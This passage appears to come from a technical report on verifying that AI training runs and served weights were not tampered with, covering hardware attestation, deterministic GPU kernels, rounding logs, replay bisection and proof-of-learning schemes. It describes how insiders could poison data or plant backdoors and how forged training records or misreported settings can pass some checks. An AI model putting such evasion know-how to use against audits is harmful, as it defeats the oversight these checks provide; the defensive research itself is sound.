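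The chip maker can fail too, but Atlas assumes hardware without known flaws and excludes physical attacks. Published attacks have weakened these assumptions. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack that defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA if the attacker has physical access, and Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) finds that the record of vulnerabilities grows every year. Attestation is therefore better evidence against tampering by an engineer who logs in remotely than by someone who works in the data centre.

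### AICert: fine-tuning with a security chip

Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe an earlier and simpler design, AICert, in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security. They argue that outsiders can't check a developer's account of training by repeating the run, because a second run costs too much and gives different weights. They therefore propose that hardware should certify the run while it happens. Open-1B, a pretraining run that outsiders can re-run step by step, has since weakened their argument against repeating the run.

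The hardware is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security component found in most servers. It has registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. To add a measurement, the TPM appends the new hash to the register's current value, hashes the combination and stores the result. If a machine loads its firmware, then its bootloader, then its operating system, the final value depends on all three and on their order. An intruder who has loaded an altered bootloader can't get back to the expected value without restarting the machine.

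AICert starts a cloud machine with a known set of software, and the TPM measures that software as it loads. AICert then hashes the fine-tuning settings and data, runs the job, hashes the finished weights, and adds the input and output hashes to two more TPM registers. It then requests a quote, a signed copy of all the register values. A user who receives the quote can check that the expected software ran and compare the hashes with those of the data and weights they have.

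A TPM only measures, so the job can use ordinary GPUs, and Mithril Security advertises no slowdown during training. But a TPM does not shield the job's memory as a trusted execution environment does, so anyone who broke into the machine after the measurements could interfere with training and still receive a clean certificate. The TPM may also be less secure than it sounds, because large cloud companies mostly offer virtual ones, which Mithril Security describes as software created by the cloud provider's own systems. On Microsoft's Azure, the only cloud that AICert supports, Microsoft also issues the certificate for the key that signs the quote. Relying on Microsoft may be a good trade for an AI lab worried about its own staff, since a rogue engineer at the lab has no special power over Microsoft, but a lab that runs its own data centres would be vouching for itself.

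Aguirre and Millet oversell the result in places. They write that a verifier can attest that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", yet they also list detecting poisoned data and models as a problem the project has yet to address. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* is more careful. It says the certificate shows only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and that users have to check the content of that data themselves, which leaves claims 3 and 4 open.

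So AICert offers evidence only for claim 2, and only for one stage, since it takes the base model as an input without checking its origins. It cannot establish claim 1 on its own, because a company could hold a certificate for one set of weights and serve another. The project is still a proof of concept. It handles only fine-tuning on data publicly available online, no outside party has audited it, and Mithril Security advises against using it in production.

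### Checking the weights on a running server

A user who sends a question to a model over the internet cannot hash its weights. Attestation can help, but it usually covers only the software present when a machine starts, and servers load the weights later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from protected hardware, solves this by putting the weights' expected hash into the startup settings.

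Tinfoil packs the weights into a read-only disk image, splits it into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, but the root is only 32 bytes. The operating system receives the root when the machine starts, and the processor includes it in the signed measurement. After that, dm-verity, a part of Linux, hashes every block the serving program reads and follows the tree up to the root. If one bit is wrong, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

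dm-verity closes a gap that file signing leaves open. If a server checks a file's signature at 9:00 and reads the file at 9:05, an attacker has five minutes to change it on disk. dm-verity checks the data as the server reads it. Its hash tree adds 0.8 per cent to the size of the image, about what you would expect from 32 bytes of hash for every 4,096 bytes of data. Loading from a fast disk takes about 80 per cent longer in the worst case, but answering questions is no slower afterwards.

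For a public model, a user can download the same files, compute the root and compare it with the one in the server's signed report. A company that keeps its weights secret can publish only the root. Users then know that they are getting the same model every day, but not what that model is. If an outside auditor has tested a model and published its root with the results, users can also confirm that they are talking to the model the auditor tested.

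The industry group behind the TPM warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* that attestations have no effect on security if they end up in a log nobody reads. Tinfoil's client can refuse to connect if the attestation fails, and a company can also encrypt its weights and release the key only to machines with the right measurement. The engineer could still run her own model on another machine, but that machine could not produce a report with the approved root.

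Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer protects them, but researchers are working on checks for this stage. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system for models on personal devices. A timer in protected hardware periodically triggers a check of a few layers, and the system stops the model if a layer fails. *SILK* (2026) proposes a chip design that checks data as it streams in from memory. On a model with half a billion weights, it added 0.41 per cent to the time needed to read them all, compared with 1.95 per cent for a conventional method.

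Insider tampering with weights in GPU memory is less of a concern than tampering on disk. The insider would have to alter the weights in memory on every server and do it again after every restart, and each attempt would give spot checks another chance to catch it.

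## Why the same run gives different weights, and how that has been fixed

An auditor who relies on attestation has to trust a chip maker. Replaying the training run avoids this, but it only exposes tampering if an honest re-run gives the recorded weights bit for bit. Often it doesn't, because two runs with the same data, code and seed may add the same numbers in a different order. GPUs round the result of nearly every addition, so a different order can give a different sum.

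### Why order matters

FP16 is a common format that stores a number in 16 bits. Its largest value is 65504, and the values just below that are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add three FP16 numbers in two ways:

- (65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

In the second sum, the exact result inside the brackets is −65503. FP16 cannot represent that number, so the processor rounds it to −65504 and the 1 disappears.

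Longer number formats lose less precision, but they still round. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Such errors grow during training because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained an image classifier and a small language model on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on, and the finished models gave different predictions.

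A hash comparison fails in the same way whether rounding changed one bit or an insider added a thousand poisoned examples.

### Six sources of difference

A GPU carries out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, with a small program called a kernel. Six things can change the order in which kernels add numbers or the way they round them:

1. Reduction order. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. One kernel might add eight numbers from left to right, while another adds them in pairs and then adds the pairs. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, find that this grouping affects the final bits more than anything else.
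2. Atomic additions. Sometimes many cores add to one shared total. An atomic addition guarantees that every contribution counts, but the order depends on which core finishes first. According to Thinking Machines, language models rarely need these when producing text. Training is different, because a common kernel for the backward pass (the stage that works out the corrections to the weights) uses them, and a popular version without them does 40 per cent more arithmetic.
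3. Batch size. Servers handle several requests at once, and the number of requests affects which kernel they use. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. This matters in reinforcement learning, where servers generate the rollouts.
4. Chip generation. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices in special units called tensor cores, whose internal order of addition is built into the silicon. To add 16 products to a running total, the Ampere generation adds the first eight and then the other eight. Hopper, its successor, adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit of precision.
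5. Communication between machines. Each GPU works out corrections, called gradients, for its share of the batch, and the machines then add them up. They may pass partial sums around a ring or combine them in a tree, and a different number of machines changes the grouping. *DeepSeek-V4* describes another method, in which each machine collects the pieces and adds them itself at 32-bit precision. DeepSeek also rounds some gradients up or down at random before sending them, so a replay would need the same random choices.
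6. Library choice. Most software leaves matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, a closed NVIDIA library that picks kernels by rules NVIDIA does not fully disclose. Other software uses an autotuner, which times many kernels on the machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of GPU. It picked the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine.

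Some mismatches are not caused by arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues found that up to 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs when their tests ran past midnight, because a template inserted the current date into the prompt.

### The same kind of machine, or any machine

If the lab keeps the hardware, software and settings constant, only atomic additions can make a training run nondeterministic. The other sources of variation give the same result every time if someone records and restores the conditions.

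| Source | Can results differ on the same machine? | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction order | No, with the same kernel and settings | The kernel and its settings |
| Atomic additions | Yes | A different kernel |
| Batch size | Only if the batch size varies | The batch size at every pass |
| Chip generation | No | The same GPU model, or an exact simulation |
| Communication | Only if the order of addition varies | The number and layout of GPUs, and the method of adding |
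| Library choice | Only after an update or a new autotuner search | Exact versions and the kernels chosen |

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on ordinary software for running language models, with no deterministic settings switched on. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave bit-identical results, except with some compressed models, because of a kernel that used atomic additions. Two A100 GPUs from different cloud providers also gave identical results, so an auditor needs the same model of GPU but not the same physical card. But major library updates shifted the values inside the model by 1 to 5 per cent.

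Those tests covered only the use of finished models. Training adds the backward pass and far more traffic between machines. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that swaps in kernels that give the same result every time, and stops with an error if an operation has no such kernel.

Deterministic training dates back to at least 2022, when Google's paper on its PaLM language model described training as bitwise reproducible from a checkpoint, meaning that a restarted run on the same system would give identical weights. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) released *Levanter*, training code from Stanford that has the same property even when the cloud provider interrupts a job.

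Getting the same bits on different hardware is harder. An auditor might need to do this if the lab has retired its old GPUs or the only independent machines available are of another type. Cooper and colleagues did it for the main layers of a language model by avoiding tensor cores. Their kernels use the GPU's general-purpose units, which follow a published arithmetic standard, and fix the order of addition for each matrix size. The kernels gave identical results on three GPU generations in all seven test cases. An earlier method, which also calculated at 32-bit precision but left the choice of kernel to NVIDIA's library, did not match across all three generations in any of the seven.

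The new kernels are 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as that earlier method, but Badash and colleagues say tensor cores are ten or more times as fast as general-purpose units for some calculations. Few labs would give up that speed across a whole frontier run. RepOps, the library used for the Open-1B pretraining run, is meant to achieve the same goal for training.

### Rounding logs

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's method lets the two parties use different GPUs. Differences between chips first appear in the last few bits of a number, so the trainer calculates at 64-bit precision and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. The rounding usually removes these differences.

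Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to two decimal places. The trainer's GPU gets 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12, and the auditor's gets 0.12501, which rounds to 0.13. To prevent this, the trainer logs the direction of rounding. The auditor reads "down" in the log and also uses 0.12.

Copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 0.12001 and the auditor gets 0.11999, the trainer should round down and the auditor up, so that both get 0.12. An auditor who copied "down" would get 0.11. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values near a rounding boundary and writes "ignore" for the rest.

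Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights across every pairing of their three GPU types, for a classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. In their unoptimised prototype, training with logging took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is the bigger obstacle. After compression, the language model's log took 20 MB per 512-token training step, or about 40 KB per token, although the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries. At that rate, fine-tuning Rufus-Air on 44.5 billion tokens would produce a 1.7-petabyte log, and a larger model would need more storage per token. The experiments also used one GPU at a time and did not cover training across many machines.

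The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If 20 values in a step lie close enough to a boundary, she can choose among about a million (2²⁰) slightly different outcomes, and the auditor will accept any of them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that she couldn't plant a backdoor of her choice this way, because she would still have to train on the declared data. They leave a full analysis to future work.

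### Finding the first bad step

Once both parties can get identical weights, they can settle a dispute by repeated halving, a procedure that Srivastava and colleagues adapted from work on blockchains. The trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals during the run and stores the hashes in a Merkle tree. The auditor repeats the run, builds a second tree and compares the roots. If they differ, the search goes as follows:

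1. The parties compare the hashes that cover the first half of the run. If these differ, the first disagreement is in that half. If they match, it is in the second.
2. They split the half that contains the disagreement and compare again.
3. They continue until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints, of which the first matches and the second doesn't.

With a hash for every step, searching a run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Suppose the engineer slips her two hundred conversations into the data at step 700,000. The hashes agree up to step 699,999, so the search ends at step 700,000. A judge can re-run that one step to see which party is right, and investigators know which batch to read first.

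The judge's re-run also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

Without control over rounding, this search would be useless, because it would end at the first step where the two GPUs rounded differently, probably near the start of the run, whether or not anyone had tampered with it later. The auditor must also still repeat the run, since she needs her own tree before the comparison can start.

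### Tensor-core arithmetic on an ordinary processor

Hawkeye avoids the extra work for the trainer, who uses normal kernels and only has to disclose the GPU type. The auditor repeats the matrix multiplications on a CPU with software that exactly reproduces the tensor cores' arithmetic.

NVIDIA doesn't publish every detail of that arithmetic, so Badash and colleagues worked out the missing ones with specially chosen inputs. In one test they gave a group of products huge values that cancel out and made all the other products tiny. If the chip adds the group together first, the huge values cancel and the tiny ones remain. If it mixes them, rounding loses some of the tiny ones. They tried every possible group on an Ampere GPU and only one cancelled cleanly, the running total plus the first eight products, so the chip must add those first. Other tests showed that Ampere keeps 24 bits during the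 addition and Hopper keeps 25, and that both cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The software matched the GPU's results bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, but it is very slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, while a data-centre GPU can do it in about a millisecond. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the software would need about 200 days on the M4 Pro to run a single training step on a million tokens for a model with 8 billion weights.

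So CPU replay suits a judge better than an auditor. The parties could keep halving a disputed step until they had narrowed their disagreement to one matrix multiplication, which the judge could check in under a minute on a machine that neither party supplied.

Badash and colleagues have not yet combined their matrix multiplications into a whole model. Cankaya, at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written a CPU program that reproduces a full inference pass through a model with 4 billion weights. The program also had to reproduce the way GPUs approximate functions such as exponentials, and copying one such instruction took a 4 GB table with the answer for every possible input. Neither project has reproduced a training step.

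Cankaya also points out that rounding errors can serve as evidence. They depend on the GPU, the library version and the batch size, so a company that misreports any of these will usually fail an exact comparison. An auditor who accepts approximate matches loses this information and gives an insider room to hide small changes.

### Deterministic kernels in a frontier model

DeepSeek took the more direct approach and rewrote its kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a training and inference system that is deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end. Batch invariance means that the result for a token stays the same, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch.

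In 2025, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the software set to choose the most probable token every time, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical throughout.

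Thinking Machines had put little effort into making those kernels fast, and they were about 20 per cent slower than cuBLAS at matrix multiplication. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

DeepSeek put in much more. Several of its changes concern the backward pass:

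- Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, normally uses atomic additions there. DeepSeek gives each of the GPU's processing units its own storage area and then adds up the areas in a fixed order.
- The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different GPUs. When several GPUs send results back to the same place, the order of arrival can vary. DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens in advance and keeps each sender's data separate.
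- For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library. It also mostly gave up split-K, a technique that cuts one long sum into parts for different cores. Split-K is fast for small batches, but the number of parts depends on the batch size. Where DeepSeek still needs it, a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.

DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure for the slowdown. It also says its matrix multiplication matches or beats split-K in most major scenarios. This is the company's own account, but it describes a production system for a model with 1.6 trillion weights, so it is better evidence about frontier training than a laboratory prototype would be.

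DeepSeek's engineers wanted determinism so that they could trace hardware faults and sudden jumps in the training loss, and so that the model would behave identically in training and in use, which also helps reinforcement learning. These reasons are largely unrelated to insider tampering, so a lab may adopt determinism even if tampering isn't its concern. To use it against tampering, the lab would also have to hash its checkpoints, keep every batch and let someone outside the training team re-run the steps. DeepSeek aims for agreement between its own pretraining, post-training and inference, so an auditor should expect to need the same type of chip to reproduce a run.

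### Rebuilding NVIDIA's closed library

Most labs still use cuBLAS, and an auditor who wants to repeat their arithmetic on other software has to know the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers. Yang, Deng and colleagues worked out that order without access to its source code.

One of their tests uses a sum of 576 terms, all zero except for a tiny first term and, somewhere after it, 1,024 and −1,024 side by side. If cuBLAS adds the tiny number and the large pair in the same part of the sum, the tiny number gets lost and the result is zero. The researchers moved the pair along one place at a time. When it reached position 192, counting from zero, the tiny number survived, because the pair was now in a separate part and cancelled out there. They moved the pair further to find the next boundary, and saw that cuBLAS had split the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

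Yang and colleagues used many such tests to write open replacement kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. On NVIDIA's GB300, the replacements matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix sizes. The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS. The replacements also matched cuBLAS on two other GPU types, except where the same bug appeared.

The speed tests compared the replacements with ordinary Triton kernels that may add in any order. The ranges cover different kinds of model layer:

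| Task | Any order | cuBLAS order |
|---|---|---|
| Large multiplications, as a share of cuBLAS speed | 61–88% | 56–93% |
| Small multiplications, as a share of cuBLAS speed | 59–88% | 50–100% |
| Multiplication combined with the next operation, as a share of the speed of cuBLAS plus a separate kernel | 85–125% | 95–168% |

A version tuned for the GB300 reached 69 to 91 per cent on large multiplications. Much of the loss therefore comes from not using cuBLAS, and fixing the order adds little to it. The last row looks better than it is because most of the gain comes from starting one kernel instead of two. Starting the kernels took up 82 per cent of the time in the cuBLAS baseline.

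The second part of the project added a mode to Triton's compiler, the program that turns kernel code into GPU instructions. Normally, the order in which numbers are added depends on how the compiler spreads the data over threads. The new mode always adds neighbouring values in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, however the data is spread. In 19 of 27 test results, its speed was within 10 per cent of the unrestricted mode's. On the older H100, six of ten kernels ran at least as fast as in the unrestricted mode. On the GB300, one kernel ran faster and the rest ran at 57 to 99 per cent of the unrestricted speed.

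An auditor could use these kernels to repeat an old run after NVIDIA has changed its library. But Yang and colleagues did not measure the effect on a whole training job, and they treat attention only in theory. They also note that a change to NVIDIA's driver can alter the final bits, because the driver sometimes does the last stage of translation.

### Bugs, faulty chips and false alarms

Even with a fixed order of addition, an untampered run can fail a replay. The cuBLAS bug could cause this. The sum of 8,648 ones should be 8,648, but on some GPUs the library returned 8,640 because it dropped the last eight terms. Which sums lose terms depends on the GPU and the library version. On the GB300, one version failed on 193 of 12,282 matrix sizes and an older one failed on 309, and no size failed on both. An auditor who replays the run with the original version will reproduce the bug and get a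 match. After an upgrade, she could get a mismatch even though nobody had tampered with the run.

Faulty hardware is harder to deal with. A GPU with a slight defect may occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. If this happens at step 41,350, the wrong number goes into the weights and affects every later step. When the auditor reruns that step on a healthy GPU, the result is different, just as it would be if someone had altered the batch.

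Deterministic replay can help to find faulty chips. Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models describes using it this way. Engineers run the same step again on other hardware, and if the results differ, they can suspect the chip, because software and rounding don't cause differences in a deterministic run. In a run that isn't deterministic, a small hardware error is hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences.

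The Gemini report's section on infrastructure also explains how Google restarted training after hardware failures. Loading a checkpoint from storage would have taken too long, so the system kept spare copies of the model in memory and continued from an intact one. A run may therefore restart from weights that were never written to disk. The lab would have to hash the copy in memory and log the restart to avoid leaving auditors with a gap in the record.

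If the auditor's own GPU caused the mismatch, a second replay on another machine will match the record. If two healthy machines agree with each other but not with the record, something went wrong in the original run, and the auditor can't tell from replay alone whether a faulty chip or an insider caused it. The lab can test the GPU that did the work and look for other mismatches involving it. But an intermittent fault may not show up again, and an insider could choose a machine already known to be unreliable.

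A lab can avoid having to decide whether a mismatch came from tampering or faulty hardware by discarding any step that fails a replay. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and discovers a mismatch at step 41,350 when the run has reached step 43,000. It goes back to the checkpoint at step 41,000, confirms that it matches the replay, and trains the last 2,000 steps again. This removes an insider's change even if she blames the hardware. It keeps the retraining short only if the lab replays steps during the run. If a mismatch turns up months later, the lab has to choose between retraining everything after that step and accepting an error it can't explain.

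## Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data: checking runs that cannot be repeated exactly

Before anyone could repeat a large training run bit for bit, researchers looked for ways to check one with approximate matches. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first such scheme, and other researchers broke it within months. A 2023 successor aimed to check which data went into a model, which is much more relevant to insider tampering.

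Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with stolen models. If two companies claim the same model, only the one that trained it should be able to show a full history of the training. The researchers also wanted to help companies that send training work to outside machines check whether it was done. Neither problem involves an employee hiding data in her own company's training run.

### A replay test with a tolerance

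In proof-of-learning, the trainer keeps a record of four things:

1. The weights after every k steps.
2. The examples in each batch, in order.
3. A hash of those examples, so that nobody can substitute others later.
4. The settings, such as the optimizer and the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step).

The verifier loads one of the saved checkpoints, W<sub>t</sub>, and trains for k steps on the recorded batches. This gives a new set of weights, W′<sub>t+k</sub>. The interval passes if

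d(W′<sub>t+k</sub>, W<sub>t+k</sub>) ≤ δ

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. Take a model with only two weights. The record has (0.500, 0.200) and the replay gives (0.503, 0.196). The straight-line distance is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005, which passes if the tolerance is 0.01. A replay that ended at (0.530, 0.240) would be 0.05 away and would fail.

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of any honest replay, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data. Jia and colleagues measured both on small image classifiers. The error was about 0.001 of the distance between separately trained models when they repeated a single step, and 0.955 of it when they repeated all 78,000 steps in one go. An honest re-run of the whole training therefore ended up almost as far from the original as a separately trained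 model, which is why the verifier replays short intervals, each starting from a saved checkpoint.

In 2021, PyTorch's deterministic settings cut the full-run error to 0.569 for one classifier and did not reduce it for the other. Jia and colleagues therefore had to assume that some noise would remain, which ruled out comparing hashes of the weights. Three years later, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's rounding logs gave exact matches even between different types of GPU.

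Replaying every interval would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier replays only the intervals in which the weights changed most. The idea was that a thief who has only the finished model must join it to a made-up history, and the join will appear as a large jump in the weights. In tests with spliced records, the jump was always the largest change. Checking only the largest change in each pass through the data was enough to find it, whereas checking one randomly chosen step per pass would have had a 1 in 390 chance.

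A run that starts from an existing model also needs a record for that model, and so on back to the first random weights. Post-training always starts from an existing model, and its many stages add to the risk of false alarms. If an honest record has a 99 per cent chance of passing at each stage, an eight-stage recipe like Rufus-Air's has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Why forged records passed

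Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model, but they could not prove it. Five months later, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used significantly less computation to forge records that passed the test.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is by Fang, Jia and colleagues, including most of the original team. They found that the earlier attack worked only if the attacker could choose how far apart the checkpoints were, which is the verifier's decision. They then found attacks that did not depend on this choice and took a fraction of the computation. One passed even when the verifier checked every interval.

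A record passes if each checkpoint is close enough to the one the verifier computes. Training produces records that pass, but so can other calculations, some of which need almost no computing power. This is partly because the noise in honest training varies from step to step, so a single tolerance wide enough for the noisiest step is too loose for the rest. If the verifier tightens the tolerance to exclude the other calculations, honest trainers start to fail as well.

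If the verifier checks only some of the intervals, a forger who knows how it chooses them can do real training in those intervals and invent the rest. Fang and colleagues point out that checking a sample is safe only if any error in the record would also show up in the sample, and that nobody knows how to choose such a sample.

They suggested scaling the tolerance to the size of the change in the weights:

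‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded change over an interval, g′ is the change in the replay, and the double bars mean length. With α set to 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time. It is still loose, because the two changes can differ in direction by up to 60 degrees. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new attacks, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as unsolved.

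But a scheme that made forgery require more computing power than training would do little against an insider. The engineer with her two hundred conversations isn't trying to save computing power. She lets the company's run go ahead as planned and adds some data to it, so nearly all of her record is genuine.

### Proving which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes proof-of-training-data, in which the trainer has to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced the weights. The trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

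Proof-of-training-data is harder than proof-of-learning, which only has to stop forgers who use fewer resources than an honest trainer would. A company that has trained on forbidden data might be willing to pay for a second run to hide it, so a proof-of-training-data has to withstand any attack that is computationally feasible. The trainer must be unable to find a different dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training, and the verifier must be able to detect invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as a set of heuristics and do not prove that they meet these two conditions.

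Their defence against a second dataset is to calculate the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d<sub>a</sub>) ∘ s<sub>rand</sub>)

H is a hash function, d₁ to d<sub>a</sub> are the training examples, and ∘ joins the pieces end to end. The trainer chooses the last piece, a 32-bit number, so that she can run the same experiment more than once. A public program then turns the seed s into the model's starting weights and the order of the examples.

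Suppose a company trains on eight files, with a seed computed from the files' hashes. The seed sets the starting weights and puts the files in the order 3, 8, 1, 6, 2, 7, 5, 4. File 6 contains something embarrassing, so after the run the company wants to declare a cleaned-up version. Changing one character of file 6 changes its hash and therefore the seed, which might now give the order 5, 1, 7, 2, 8, 4, 3, 6. The saved checkpoints come from a run with the old order and starting weights, so they don't match the new declaration.

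The seed also prevents the trainer from designing examples that push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen point in training. She would have to know the weights when the model trains on the example, but any edit to the example changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the other examples.

With a 32-bit number, the company can still try several seeds and keep the best one, unless it lets the auditor pick the number after the data is final.

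### What a model briefly remembers

The verifier still needs a way to tell whether the checkpoints really came from the declared data in the declared order. Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training moves on to other data. They measure it with

M(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out examples − loss of W on d

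where W is a checkpoint, d is an example, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The held-out examples are the last ones in the shuffled order, which the trainer leaves out of the run. A high M means the model does better on d than on similar text it has never seen. The most useful quantity is the jump between two neighbouring checkpoints:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W<sub>i</sub>) − M(d, W<sub>i−1</sub>)

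Suppose that before a stretch of training, the average held-out loss is 3.25 and the loss on one example is 3.24, so M is 0.01. After the stretch, the average held-out loss is 3.20 and the example's loss is 3.10, so M is 0.10. The increase of 0.09 suggests the model saw the example during that stretch.

One example is weak evidence because the jumps vary a lot. To check the order of the data, the verifier samples many examples from a stretch and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, each example has an even chance of being above the median, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 are above it is about 1 in 25,000.

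A similar comparison shows whether the trainer skipped some of the declared data. The verifier finds the lowest tenth of the jumps among the held-out examples and counts how many of the declared examples fall in the same range:

λ = share of declared examples in that range ÷ share of held-out examples in that range

Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, 10 per cent of which fall in the range. If the trainer skipped half of a stretch, at least 5 per cent of its declared examples should fall in the range, and λ, the ratio of the two percentages, would be at least 0.5. A λ of 0.05 therefore means the trainer skipped no more than about 5 per cent of the stretch.

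These tests take little compute because the verifier only has to run the model, not train it. Calculating four sets of losses on a 1 per cent sample of the data takes about 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original run, since each set needs about a third of the compute of training on the same text. Replaying suspicious stretches of training takes additional compute.

### Results by type of attack

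Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text from the OpenWebText dataset. The run took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used public checkpoints from three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developer has published the exact order of the training data.

On average, memorization peaked at the first checkpoint after the model saw the data. The effect was clearer in larger models and weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low. By then it was hard to see in the smallest Pythia model.

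The team then simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| What the trainer does | Memorization test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly at the join | The weights jump at the join |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The usual peaks are missing, even with a 1% sample | None needed; the held-out loss can look normal |
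| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | λ separates even the 5% case from honest training | Replay can confirm it |
| Adds undeclared data to one stretch | Nothing | The weights change more than usual, and replay gives a different result |

The skipping test worked on GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models but not on the smallest Pythia model. The seed is meant to stop two other attacks, one using specially made data and the other using conveniently chosen starting weights. Choi and colleagues argue that it does, but they did not test this experimentally.

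For insider tampering, the last row matters most. The memorization test fails because the verifier can only test text she has, and the trainer has not declared the extra data. The additions in the GPT-2 experiment were also large, either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent of computer code from GitHub, in one of the 18 stretches. In a further test on the smallest Pythia model, replay exposed an addition of about 3 per cent.

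If the trainer adds data to every stretch, none of them stands out, so the verifier has to replay a few random stretches as well as the suspicious ones. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in only a few stretches. They say the method cannot yet find inserted backdoors and would miss small direct edits to the weights. A trainer might also hide an unusually large change in the weights by misreporting the learning rate.

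The verifier also needs the company's data, code and weights, and hardware that can repeat part of the run. An internal audit team would probably have all of these already, so this part of the scheme is better suited to detecting insider tampering than to outside regulation.

### A stricter definition of security

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) return to the problem of stolen models in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, a USENIX Security paper. They argue that earlier schemes kept failing because their designers relied on intuition about what a forged record would look like. They instead start by defining what an attacker can do.

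Their attacker has the finished model and the owner's training data, and knows all of the training code, including the seed. He succeeds if he forges a training record with less effort than honest training would take and a verifier, such as a patent office, accepts it over the owner's. The definition excludes attackers with unlimited resources, who could try every possible record until one worked.

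Schemes based on replay failed under this definition because nobody had countered the attacks of 2021 and 2022. Chang, Jiang and colleagues also broke a 2023 scheme that checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints without using the training data. Its designers had assumed that an attacker would have at most about a tenth of the data and that the owner would save a checkpoint after every pass through it. When the attacker had all the data and the owner saved a checkpoint every five passes, a forged record matched the honest one on five of the six properties. The sixth was the largest change between checkpoints, which is supposed to be smaller in an honest record but was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the forged one.

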